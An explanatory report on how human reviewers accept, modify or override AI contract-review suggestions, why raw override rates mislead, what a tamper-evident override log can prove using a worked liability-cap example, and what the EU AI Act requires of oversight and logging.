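# Human Override and Rejection of AI-Generated Contract Outputs, and Whether Recording Overrides Improves Oversight

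## AI contract suggestions and what it means to override one

AI contract review is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models, to read contracts, mark problems in them and propose changes. Law firms use it, as do the legal and purchasing departments of companies and public bodies. Before a contract is signed, a human reviewer normally has the authority to accept, change or refuse each suggestion. An override is a decision not to follow a suggestion as given. Some organisations also keep an override log, a record of each suggestion and what the reviewer did with it. They hope that reviewers will catch the tool's mistakes and that recording reviewers' decisions will help them do so better.

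Legal use of generative AI is growing faster than knowledge of how well it works. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, with organisation-wide use reaching roughly 40% in 2026. Williams found little research on how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, or how easily a person can notice them. Direct evidence on contract reviewers is even scarcer, so most of the experiments below come from medicine, the military and the courts.

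### What the tools produce

The simplest output is a term the tool has extracted from the document, such as a date, a sum or a clause. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, gives the model a whole contract and a question such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The model must return the sentence that answers the question or reply that no clause does.

A risk flag marks a clause as dangerous or missing. In *RCBSF* (2026), a research system that revises contracts automatically, a language model checks contract templates for weaknesses such as uncapped liability, a duty to pay damages with no upper limit.

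A redline proposes new wording, shown as tracked insertions and deletions, such as replacing "12 months' fees" with "24 months' fees". Commercial tools often base their redlines on a playbook, the organisation's written list of preferred, fallback and unacceptable terms. According to Dynamic Business' *The best AI contract review tools in 2026* (2026), a trade guide to 49 products, producing a set of playbook-guided redlines takes minutes.

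AI tools also draft clauses from scratch. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) sets out a method for testing such drafts across 22 types of clause. One of its examples of failure is a clause that caps liability where a statute requires an exception, an error that even a well-written clause can contain.

Lastly, a tool may recommend what to do with the whole agreement, such as approving a confidentiality agreement because every term matches the playbook, or cancelling a software subscription because few staff use it. According to Dynamic Business, some platforms now approve compliant agreements with no human involvement. Those approvals have no reviewer who could override them.

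Some of these outputs are much harder to check than others. A reviewer can confirm an extracted date in seconds by looking at the page. To judge a recommendation to cancel, the reviewer may need to know who uses the service, what a replacement would cost and what the supplier is owed on termination, and little of that is in the contract.

### Accept, modify, reject, escalate

A reviewer can accept an AI suggestion, modify it, reject it or escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge. Modifying and rejecting are both overrides. Escalating leaves the decision to that other person, so it is neither an acceptance nor an override.

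*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and AI agents share, illustrates the last option with an invented example. A junior lawyer, working with an AI assistant on a services agreement that must go out at 21:00, approves what looks like a standard liability cap of 12 months' fees. At 19:30 a partner notices that the client belongs to a top tier with its own cap structure. The partner raises the cap to 24 months' fees, exempts the intellectual-property indemnity from it, and writes down why, adding that the junior should have escalated on seeing the client's name. The original clause was wrong for this client, though not badly written, and the junior did not recognise the rule that made it wrong.

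Reviewers' responses do not always fit one of the four categories. Experts using *ContraVis* (2026), a tool that shows reviewers possible contradictions between parts of a contract, compared the passages in place, then accepted some of the candidates, discarded others and "contextualized" the rest. The evaluation also showed that the tool needed to get better at telling contradictions from legal exceptions. For example, if one clause sets payment at 30 days and another allows 60 days for disputed invoices, a reviewer may agree that the two differ but see no problem. A choice between "accept" and "reject" records that judgement poorly.

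### Trusting too much and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group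 whose recommendations had no planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary practice, let alone to contracts, but they give reason to doubt that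 senior lawyers are immune to the same effect.

The closest legal evidence is more encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt-collection files against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, half of the students saw an AI recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with supporting quotations from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, although in a few cases they followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right. Being able to check quotations against the file may explain much of this, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no group received recommendations without quotations. The students also had up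 to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average four.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to 2015 research on people who abandon algorithms after seeing them err, and cites a follow-up finding that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This supports offering "modify" alongside "accept" and "reject" in a contract tool.

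People who are less likely to accept wrong advice may be no more likely to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. On the easier images with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. But the two groups failed to follow correct advice at nearly the same rate, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These last two figures probably overstate distrust of the AI, because the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

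Those percentages are shares of all the trials, including the many in which the advice was correct and nobody could have followed a wrong answer. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates of following it were about twice as high, at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

### Four outcomes, and why the override rate hides them

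To judge a reviewer's decision, one has to know whether the suggestion was any good. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Suggestion is sound | Suggestion is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Reviewer overrides | Wrong override | Correct override |

Researchers use the same grid under other names. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, calls a missed error "detrimental adherence" and a wrong override "detrimental overriding". Modification complicates the grid a little, because a reviewer can spot a real flaw in a suggestion but make a change that leaves it worse than the original, which is also a wrong override.

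The override rate is the share of suggestions that reviewers reject or modify, whether those suggestions were flawed or sound. If a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them flawed, and two reviewers each override 80, both have an override rate of 8%, even if one overrode only flawed suggestions and the other only sound ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
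| Correct overrides | 70 | 8 |
| Wrong overrides | 10 | 72 |
| Missed errors | 30 | 92 |
| Correct acceptances | 890 | 828 |
| Share of flawed suggestions caught | 70% | 8% |
| Share of sound suggestions accepted | 98.9% | 92% |

Reviewers A and B each override 80 of 1,000 suggestions, so they look the same on a dashboard that shows only the override rate. But A catches 70 of the 100 flawed suggestions, while B catches 8. B overrides 8% of the flawed suggestions and 8% of the sound ones, as one would expect from someone choosing at random. If every correct override produces the right wording and every wrong override produces the wrong wording, A finishes with 960 good results and B with 836. Accepting every suggestion unread would give 900, so B's overrides do more harm than no review.

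A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. Mondaq's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us The 48-Page Contract* describes a lawyer asking AI what a draft has missed and getting six points back. Three are usually worthless, two the lawyer has already considered and rejected, and the sixth is occasionally worth researching. That is an override rate of at least 83%, yet the lawyer finds the exercise worthwhile. A good reviewer's override rate should also fall if a new version of the tool makes fewer mistakes, and a manager watching only that rate could mistake the improvement for complacency.

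Two rates together measure oversight, one for each column of the grid: how often the reviewer accepts sound output and how often the reviewer catches flawed output. Williams treats these as the two measurements of "appropriate reliance", the research term for relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measurements, makes the same distinction between how often people adopt AI advice and whether they were right to.

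Calculating either rate requires knowing the correct answers. Experimenters know them because they plant the errors or label the cases in advance. A legal department does not, so it would have to add known errors to the queue or ask a second lawyer to re-read a sample of decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a proposal of the first kind, "reliance drills" that test whether staff rely too heavily on AI.

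Even a perfect answer key for the suggestions would miss what Williams calls errors of omission, which are absent from the output, as opposed to errors of commission, which are present in it. If a tool never flags a dangerous clause, the reviewer has no suggestion to override and the log has no entry. Omissions can be common. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a small open model for Japanese law, was tested on listing the risks, negotiating points and revisions that a clause from the other side called for. With extra training on contracts, it covered 24% of the points in the official commentary. Larger commercial models may well do better, but a reviewer who only answered this model's suggestions would have had nothing to respond to on the other 76%.

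### Three things a record might do

Recording overrides could improve oversight by changing how reviewers decide. A reviewer who must give a reason, or who expects a colleague to read it, may check the AI's suggestion more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists greater accountability among the remedies for automation bias, though the research behind that remedy concerns automation other than AI. Recording could also weaken oversight if only overrides require an explanation, because accepting a suggestion would then take less effort than rejecting it. In an annotation experiment that the report cites, people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort.

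A record also lets someone else check the decision later. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a third party can check a decision only if they can find the condition under which it would have gone the other way. Without that condition, nobody can tell the decision from a rubber stamp. An entry that reads "Approved because the client is not in the top tier" meets this standard because anyone can look up the client's tier, whereas "Approved" alone gives no condition to check. To support such checks, an override log must also include accepted suggestions. All 92 of Reviewer B's missed errors are among the 920 suggestions that B accepted, so an auditor who reads only the overrides would find none of them.

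Finally, a record of overrides supplies data for correcting the tool. If reviewers keep rejecting the same redline, the playbook may be out of date or the model may be misreading it, and someone can fix the cause so that reviewers don't have to keep dealing with the same error. But the data is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgment. A developer who treated all 80 of Reviewer A's overrides as corrections would be wrong in 10 cases. Doing the same with Reviewer B's overrides would be wrong in 72 cases and would train the tool to repeat B's mistakes.

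A log can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Writing down a reason may make a reviewer think even if nobody reads it, and engineers may use a log that never reaches an auditor. The test for each case below is therefore whether recording changed what reviewers decided, whether anyone later checked the record, and whether anyone used it to correct the tool.

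## A contract review tool: from suggested redline to logged rejection

Suppose a software supplier is negotiating a $300,000-a-year contract with a retail chain. The retailer's draft caps the supplier's liability at 24 months' fees, or $600,000, and the supplier's AI tool suggests lowering the cap to 12 months. The supplier's lawyer rejects the redline because the retailer agreed to a term of three years instead of one in return for the higher cap.

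The deal is fictional, but the steps below are those of a real contract system from the business-software company Workday. *Contract Management and Document Intelligence* (2026) is the system's manual. Workday added AI review of whole contracts against a playbook in May 2026.

### From upload to signature

A salesperson opens a ticket, which is the record used to track a contract through the system. The salesperson then fills in a form about the deal and uploads the retailer's draft. The AI review only works on Word files, so someone has to convert a PDF first.

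An administrator has already written the playbook. Each rule has a name and an instruction for the model, such as "The supplier's liability cap should not exceed 12 months' fees". The administrator can link a rule to approved wording labelled "preferred", "fallback" or "walk away". In this example, 12 months is the preferred cap, 24 months is a fallback that needs the commercial director's approval, and anything higher is unacceptable. Rules can also be conditional. Law Insider's *What Is an AI Contract Playbook?*, a vendor's guide, describes a rule that recommends an exception for gross negligence when an indemnity cap is below the contract's total value and the draft has no such exception.

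The lawyer opens the draft, picks the playbook and runs the review. Workday tells users to run the review before editing by hand, because earlier edits can put the redlines in the wrong place. The model compares the document with every rule and sorts the results into "Review Required" and "No Issues Found". The liability cap appears under "Review Required", with a redline that changes "twenty-four" to "twelve" and a short explanation that the cap exceeds the preferred position.

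The rationale is correct, but the model had no access to the email in which the commercial director approved the trade. Dunnett, a product manager at the vendor Wordsmith AI, describes this as the general limit of playbook review. A playbook contains nothing about a Friday deadline or a concession the company has already made, so the tool raises flags that lawyers will override. Dunnett is promoting a product that takes such facts as input, but the limit applies to any tool that is given only the contract and the playbook.

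For each finding, the lawyer can accept, modify or reject the redline. An accepted redline goes into the draft as a tracked change, but a rejected one leaves the draft unchanged, so the company needs a log if it wants to know later whether anyone considered a 12-month cap. Workday's *Review Documents with AI Playbooks* describes feedback on a rejection as optional.

Workday then emails the contract to the people who must approve it, with buttons to approve it, reject it or open the ticket. Rejecting at this stage stops the whole contract, whereas the lawyer rejected only one proposed change, so a log should use different words for the two.

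After the last approval, a coordinator sends the contract to an e-signature service such as Docusign or uploads a copy that the parties signed elsewhere. Staff complete any remaining tasks, and the system archives the contract.

### The log entry

A full entry for the lawyer's decision could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 412 |
| Suggestion | Replace "twenty-four (24) months' fees" with "twelve (12) months' fees" |
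| Tool's rationale | Cap exceeds the preferred position of 12 months' fees |
| Source clause | Clause 11.2, retailer's draft, version 3: "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed twenty-four (24) months' fees." |
| Model | Contract model 4.1, release of 28 September 2026 |
| Playbook | Supplier sales agreements, version 7, rule 3 |
| Reviewer | R. Haddad, commercial counsel |
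| Time | Suggestion shown 12 October 2026, 14:06; decision 14:19 |
| Action | Rejected, as a single decision |
| Final text | "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed twenty-four (24) months' fees." |
| Reason code | Commercial trade |
| Reason | Retailer accepted a three-year term in return for the 24-month cap. Commercial director approved on 8 October; email attached to ticket. |
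| Hash of entry 411 | 7b1e…c40a |
| Hash of entry 412 | e93d…1f72 |

The reason is the most valuable part of entry 412 for anyone checking the decision later, because they can easily verify the three-year term in the contract and the approval in the email. Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* describes a company that finds three off-market liability clauses among its contracts and wants to know whether each had a commercial reason or was overlooked. The article proposes using AI to infer the answer from the rest of the contract. That can produce a plausible reason for a clause that nobody noticed, whereas entry 412 is evidence from the time of the decision.

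The final text matters most when a reviewer modifies a suggestion. If Haddad had settled on 18 months, an auditor could not tell from "modified" alone whether the cap went up or down. But the field records only the wording at 14:19 on 12 October. Negotiators may change the clause again before signature, so the entry also needs a link to the signed contract.

*AI Recommendation Traceability Standards for Enterprise Contracting in 2026*, by the contract software vendor Sirion, recommends recording similar fields, along with reviewers' reasons for approvals as well as rejections and a confidence score for each suggestion. Such scores can mislead. In *ContraVis*, the tool that looks for contradictions in contracts, the model itself generates a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers have not calibrated against experts' decisions. They advise using the score to decide what to review first,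 not as the probability that the model is right.

Existing audit records can contain much less than entry 412. Microsoft automatically logs the use of its Copilot assistant, including in Word. The log records who used Copilot, when, on which file and with which version of which model. Its common fields do not include whether the user accepted or dismissed an edit. The log also omits the text of prompts and responses, and Microsoft directs customers to separate search tools for that text. An auditor could learn from the log that Haddad used Copilot on the retailer's draft that afternoon, but not that Copilot suggested 12 months or that Haddad rejected the suggestion.

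### Design choices and their costs

**One decision per change, or "accept all".** Microsoft's legal tool for Word has an "Accept" button for each redline and an "Accept All" button that inserts every redline at once. If a review produces 40 suggestions, accepting them all at once saves 39 clicks and perhaps an hour of reading. In the example, it would also have cut the cap to 12 months and broken the bargain with the retailer. The redlines go in as tracked changes, so a careful second reading could still catch the mistake. A company could allow bulk acceptance for definitions and formatting but require separate decisions on liability, indemnities and termination. Someone would have to sort the rules by risk in advance, and changes under a high-risk rule sorted as low-risk could be accepted without individual review. Whether or not the company restricts bulk acceptance, the log should mark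 it so that nobody later counts one click as 40 separate decisions.

"Accept" can refer to two different steps in contract review. Thomson Reuters' *Use CoCounsel for Microsoft Word for contract review* describes how users click "Accept" to insert the AI's wording, then accept or reject the edit in Word's Track Changes. A log that records only the first step can show wording as accepted even if a lawyer later removed it.

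Reviewers can record the reason for a rejection as a code, as free text, or as both. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count. If 60 of 80 rejections of the 12-month rule carry the code "commercial trade", the preferred position is probably out of date. But the code on entry 412 would fit either a good trade or a bad one. The sentence beneath it lets a colleague tell which it was, though free text takes a minute to type and is harder to search. Using both is sensible for important clauses and probably too much work for a change of punctuation. It would take an experiment to find out whether having to give a reason also makes reviewers decide better.

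**Who may override alone.** LegalSifter, another vendor, says a playbook should set approval thresholds and specify who handles anything beyond them. In the example, Haddad can reject the redline because the director has already approved 24 months. Without that approval, Haddad would have to escalate, and the answer to a 36-month cap should normally be no. Low thresholds slow deals and send senior people so many requests that they may stop reading them properly, while high thresholds leave large risks to one person.

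The software does not necessarily keep these roles separate. Workday lets the person who submitted a ticket also serve as its reviewer and as the coordinator of the review, so a salesperson with a commission at stake could approve the contract unless an administrator sets up the workflow differently. Administrators can also set a workflow to skip review. In Workday's example, a confidentiality agreement skips review unless the submitter answers "yes" when asked whether the legal department needs to see it.

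### What a tamper-evident log can prove

Suppose in 2028 the software loses the retailer's stock records, and the retailer claims $550,000. The cap the AI suggested would have limited the supplier's liability to $300,000. Several people now have a motive to change entry 412, including a director who regrets approving the trade.

Sirion recommends cryptographically sealed log entries that nobody can alter. One common way to build such a log is to make it append-only, so that users can add entries but never edit or delete them, and to link the entries with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string.

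In a chained log, the hash of each entry depends on the hash before it:

h₄₁₂ = H(h₄₁₁ ‖ e₄₁₂)

Here H is the hash function, e₄₁₂ is the text of entry 412, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If someone deletes the words "Commercial director approved", the altered text no longer produces the stored hash, e93d…1f72. If they also replace the stored hash, entry 413 fails the same check, because its hash was calculated from the old one. To hide the change, they must recalculate every hash from entry 412 to the end of the log.

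An administrator with full control of the system could do that in seconds. The supplier therefore has to keep copies of the latest hash where the administrator cannot reach them, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. A rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copy. Someone could still alter entries made since the last copy, or delete the newest entries from the end of the log without leaving a gap.

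An ordinary version history gives weaker protection. In Workday's document archive, users with editing rights can replace a version, drag versions into a different order or delete the latest one, and the system then renumbers the versions. Workday also keeps audit logs, but the version list alone does not prove the order in which the drafts appeared.

Hashes protect an entry only after it is written. They cannot show whether the recorded reason was true, whether other decisions went unlogged, or whether anyone read the clause. Entry 412 shows 13 minutes between the suggestion and the decision, which Haddad could have spent checking the director's email or doing something unrelated. An approver can press the button in Workday's email without opening the attached contract, and the record of that approval will be as tamper-proof as any other.

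A log can even contain decisions that nobody made. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment on debt-collection files, the website saved each student's answers after ten minutes and marked any unanswered requirement as "satisfied". That rule was reasonable for an experiment, but in a company's log it would show a clause as approved when the reviewer had run out of time, unless the log recorded automatic answers separately.

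### Where the trace breaks

The record probably breaks most often at the word processor. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession, and all of them used Microsoft Word or Google Docs. Workday can open contracts in desktop Word, copy the edits back and log the changes from those sessions. But users can also download a draft, edit it on their own computer and upload the result. If Haddad rejects the redline in the tool and later types "eighteen" in Word, the log still shows a rejection even though the contract now contains a compromise. If a lawyer pastes in the AI's wording, the contract contains an AI-written clause with no recorded acceptance.

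Lawyers commonly remove tracked changes and comments before sending a contract to the other side, because they can reveal how far a client is willing to go. The other side marks up the clean copy and returns it. Workday can compare any two Word versions and generate a new redline showing what changed. However, it cannot identify which changes began as AI suggestions, or why a reviewer accepted them, unless the log refers to clauses in a way that still works after they are renumbered.

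Repeated reviews can inflate the override rate. Workday's AI review does not retain which suggestions a reviewer accepted in earlier versions, and it may make the same recommendations on a new draft. The 24-month cap still breaks the 12-month rule, so a tool with no record of earlier decisions will probably flag it each time the retailer returns a draft. A single disagreement could then be counted as three rejections over three rounds of negotiation. Linking each log entry to earlier ones on the same clause would fix the count.

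An auditor who wants to know why the tool suggested 12 months cannot rely on running it again, because the vendor may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give different answers to the same question. The log must therefore store the suggestion and the model version that produced it.

The log also needs a copy of the rules as they stood at the time of the review, because the playbook can change too. Administrators of Workday's tool can edit a rule repeatedly and reuse it in several playbooks. If they change the approved wording in the clause library, they must update the rules that refer to it by hand. A company could therefore adopt 24 months as its new standard while the AI still recommends 12, and an auditor who saw only the new standard would wonder why Haddad needed a commercial reason. Microsoft's tool turns an uploaded playbook into rules and lets the user edit them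 before the review starts, so even the original playbook file may not show which rules the model applied.

The record may also expire before the contract does. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days by default, so a record from 12 October 2026 would expire in April 2027, about two and a half years before the three-year contract ends. Sirion recommends keeping records for six to 24 months, citing legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, but even 24 months would not cover the contract's last year. The chat itself may not be kept at all. According to Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the documentation for its contract assistant in Word, the company does not maintain chat logs and users cannot download them.

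A customer that negotiates a longer log retention period can still lose it. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* warns that a standard clause allowing a vendor to update its service may also let it shorten log retention, move detailed audit functions to a more expensive subscription, or change which actions it records. The article suggests negotiating a promise not to weaken the logs materially, notice of significant changes, or a right to terminate if a critical function disappears. Regularly exporting the log to the customer's own storage would be a useful backup, since terminating the contract does not restore deleted records.

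Finally, reviewers may not want to write down their real reasons, because a court may order a company to hand over its log in a lawsuit. An entry such as "We accepted the higher cap because sales needed the deal this quarter, although the backup feature is unreliable" would be honest, but it could help the retailer's lawyers. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, may not cover a business reason in a system that sales staff can read, and the rules differ between countries. A cautious lawyer may therefore write only "commercial reasons".

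Law Insider's *Why AI Pilots Fail* says lawyers are similarly reluctant to write playbooks because doing so forces them to expose their judgement. An override log would expose it on every deal, with the reviewer's name attached. A company could keep plain facts in the log, such as the three-year term and the approval date, and put legal assessments in a restricted file. If the log included the file's hash, the company could later show, without revealing the file's contents, that nobody had altered it. However, the people who use the log to improve the playbook would not see some of the best explanations.

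### The University of California San Diego

UC San Diego's *Contract Review* describes a contract tool already in use. The university's purchasing staff send contracts to a monitored inbox or portal. The system extracts the clauses, compares them with the university's approved legal positions and template terms, and returns a draft with comments and redlines. It covers more than 50 categories of risk, including liability, intellectual property and data. A qualified reviewer must approve the findings and every proposed change before anyone uses them, and the system cannot approve or sign a contract.

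For confidentiality agreements and standard terms and conditions, average review time fell 91%, from 120 minutes to 11. The university does not explain how it measured the 120 minutes or how many contracts each average covers, but a reduction this large is unlikely to be just a measurement error.

The university reports results only for time. Its measurement plan also lists completeness, agreement between reviewers and the tool, rework and escalations, but the university gives no figures for these. It also reports no override rate or count of missed errors, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers now catch more or fewer bad clauses than before. An agreement figure would not settle this, for the same reason that an override rate would not. A rework figure would be more informative if it counted contracts that came back because the reviewer had missed a problem.

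Eleven minutes also limits how closely a reviewer can check a contract before approving it. Spread evenly over 50 categories, it comes to about 13 seconds each. Reviewers presumably spend most of the time on the clauses the tool has flagged and rely on it for the others, so a bad clause it failed to flag would go unnoticed. The university could test this by having staff re-review 20 finished contracts by the old method, without seeing the AI's output. At 120 minutes each, that would take 40 hours, roughly the time the tool saves on 22 contracts.

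### Do legal reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Worledge and colleagues measured accuracy, which San Diego left out, though with law students working on court files rather than purchasing staff working on contracts. Their AI assistant saved about a quarter of the time, far less than San Diego's 91%.

The researchers sorted the defects in the files by seriousness. They then compared students who had the AI with students who didn't, measuring how often each group caught the defects and how often it passed sound files.

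| Kind of defect | Defective files caught, without AI | Defective files caught, with AI | Sound files passed, without AI | Sound files passed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment (11 files) | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount (18 files) | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs an amended filing (44 files) | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The AI helped students catch more defects of every kind without making them reject many more sound files. But there were few defective files, so the rise from 73% to 82% in the first row represents one additional file.

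Students working with the AI were also more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest the students were doing more than approving its answers. The exception was checking that the amount requested matched the original complaint, where the AI alone was right 93% of the time and students using it were right 91% of the time. Some of their overrides on that requirement were therefore probably wrong.

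The largest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt and by 47% on the date of the last payment. Contract reviewers might see similar gains on renewal dates or payment terms. A quotation from clause 11.2 would help Haddad confirm that the liability cap is 24 months, but the fact that justifies the rejection is in an email outside the contract.

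The study also indicates how well people do without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Another 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount, and 32% needed amendments. A contract department that expects perfection from its AI-assisted reviewers, instead of comparing them with its own earlier work, could reject a tool that would have made it more accurate.

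Other experiments that Worledge and colleagues summarise suggest that AI saves time more than it improves quality. In a study of 59 law students, access to GPT-4 made drafting much faster, with little or no change in quality. Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In the experiment closest to contract work, four intellectual property lawyers saved substantial time when they used an AI system to check dataset licences, but the researchers did not measure how this affected their accuracy.

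*ContraVis* has been shown to only three contract lawyers, all from one Brazilian firm, in sessions of about 30 minutes. Reviewers can choose "true contradiction", "false contradiction" or a label for exceptions, which records a judgement they couldn't express by only accepting or rejecting.

The researchers tested the software without lawyers on four contracts of 15 to 55 pages, planting five contradictions in each. ContraVis found 15 of the 20, while the same language model found eight without the tool's map of related paragraphs. ContraVis also flagged 13 passages that did not match a planted contradiction. A lawyer who correctly dismissed all 13 would have an override rate of 46% and would still miss the five contradictions that the tool did not flag.

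All three lawyers agreed that ContraVis was useful for real contract review, and they particularly valued comparing the passages in context. The researchers did not measure how many contradictions the lawyers caught, or whether the tool changed that number. One lawyer agreed that they would use ContraVis in their own work, one was neutral, and one disagreed, preferring an AI assistant already built into the firm's workflow.

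## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and the duties of lawyers

Vendors such as Sirion cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to keep override logs. The Act, a 2024 regulation, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as "high-risk", and those duties include letting people override outputs and keeping logs. Most software for reviewing commercial contracts falls outside that class. Lawyers' professional rules and ordinary contract law affect it more directly.

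### Overriding and logging under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the liability-cap example, the software vendor would be the provider and Haddad's employer the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and stop the system safely. These requirements are from the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, which the European Commission publishes online.

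A "reject" button meets the requirement for an override, but it may not be enough to reverse an output. If the software has already notified a supplier that its contract is ending, the company may need the supplier's agreement to withdraw the notice.

The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, as the trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI showed. Article 14 sets no minimum share of flawed outputs that overseers must catch.

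Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes in the system, and events the provider and deployer need for their own monitoring.

Neither article requires reviewers to record their reasons. Article 12 concerns events that the system records automatically, whereas a reason has to come from a person. Its most detailed list is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even there, the verifiers do not have to explain why they agreed. Poland's former rules on job centres did require clerks to justify departing from the algorithm.

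It is less clear whether Article 12 requires a log of the override itself. If reviewers keep rejecting the same recommendation, the system may have developed a fault, so a regulator could reasonably treat each rejection as a relevant event. But the article does not mention rejections, and a provider could argue that recording the output is enough.

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to give reasons. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms someone, that person can usually ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A company that let a consultant's contract lapse because an AI system recommended it might have to answer such a request a year later. An entry like Haddad's would help the company answer accurately, but the Act does not require the company to write one when it makes the decision.

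Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article contains the 24 months that Sirion gives as the upper end of the Act's retention period, and a suitable period for long contracts could exceed it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who is formally allowed to reject a recommendation but has no time to read it arguably lacks the "necessary support". Deployers must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

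### Is contract software "high-risk"?

The Act does not classify AI that manages ordinary commercial contracts as high-risk. Sirion's guide nevertheless gives AI for contract lifecycle management, which handles contracts from drafting to expiry, as an example of a high-risk system. Elsewhere the guide refers more cautiously to contract tools "classified as high-risk", but claims that these must record their "decision rationale", which Article 12 does not mention.

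An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as part of a medical device, or because it has a purpose listed in Annex III. Contract software does not normally fall into the first category. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and the courts, and the list of uses within those areas is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The list does not include reviewing or managing commercial contracts.

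Some contract decisions fall under Annex III, mostly because they affect a person's work or credit. The first row below is based on the fact that Annex III has no matching entry, and the others are based on the Commission's explanations and examples.

| What the AI does | In Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redlines a supply contract between two companies | No | No listed use matches |
| Assesses whether a corporate customer can pay | No | The credit entry covers natural persons only |
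| Scores a consumer's creditworthiness before a loan agreement | Yes | The person is the one assessed |
| Recommends not renewing an employee's fixed-term contract | Yes | Non-renewal counts as ending the work relationship |
| Reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract will soon expire | Yes, but it can be exempt | The system makes no evaluation or recommendation |
| Shortlists individual freelancers | Yes | This is recruitment or selection |
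| Ranks self-employed outside lawyers by response time and ratings | Yes | Their behaviour affects who gets the work |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare court documents | No | The entry covers tools for courts and those acting for them |

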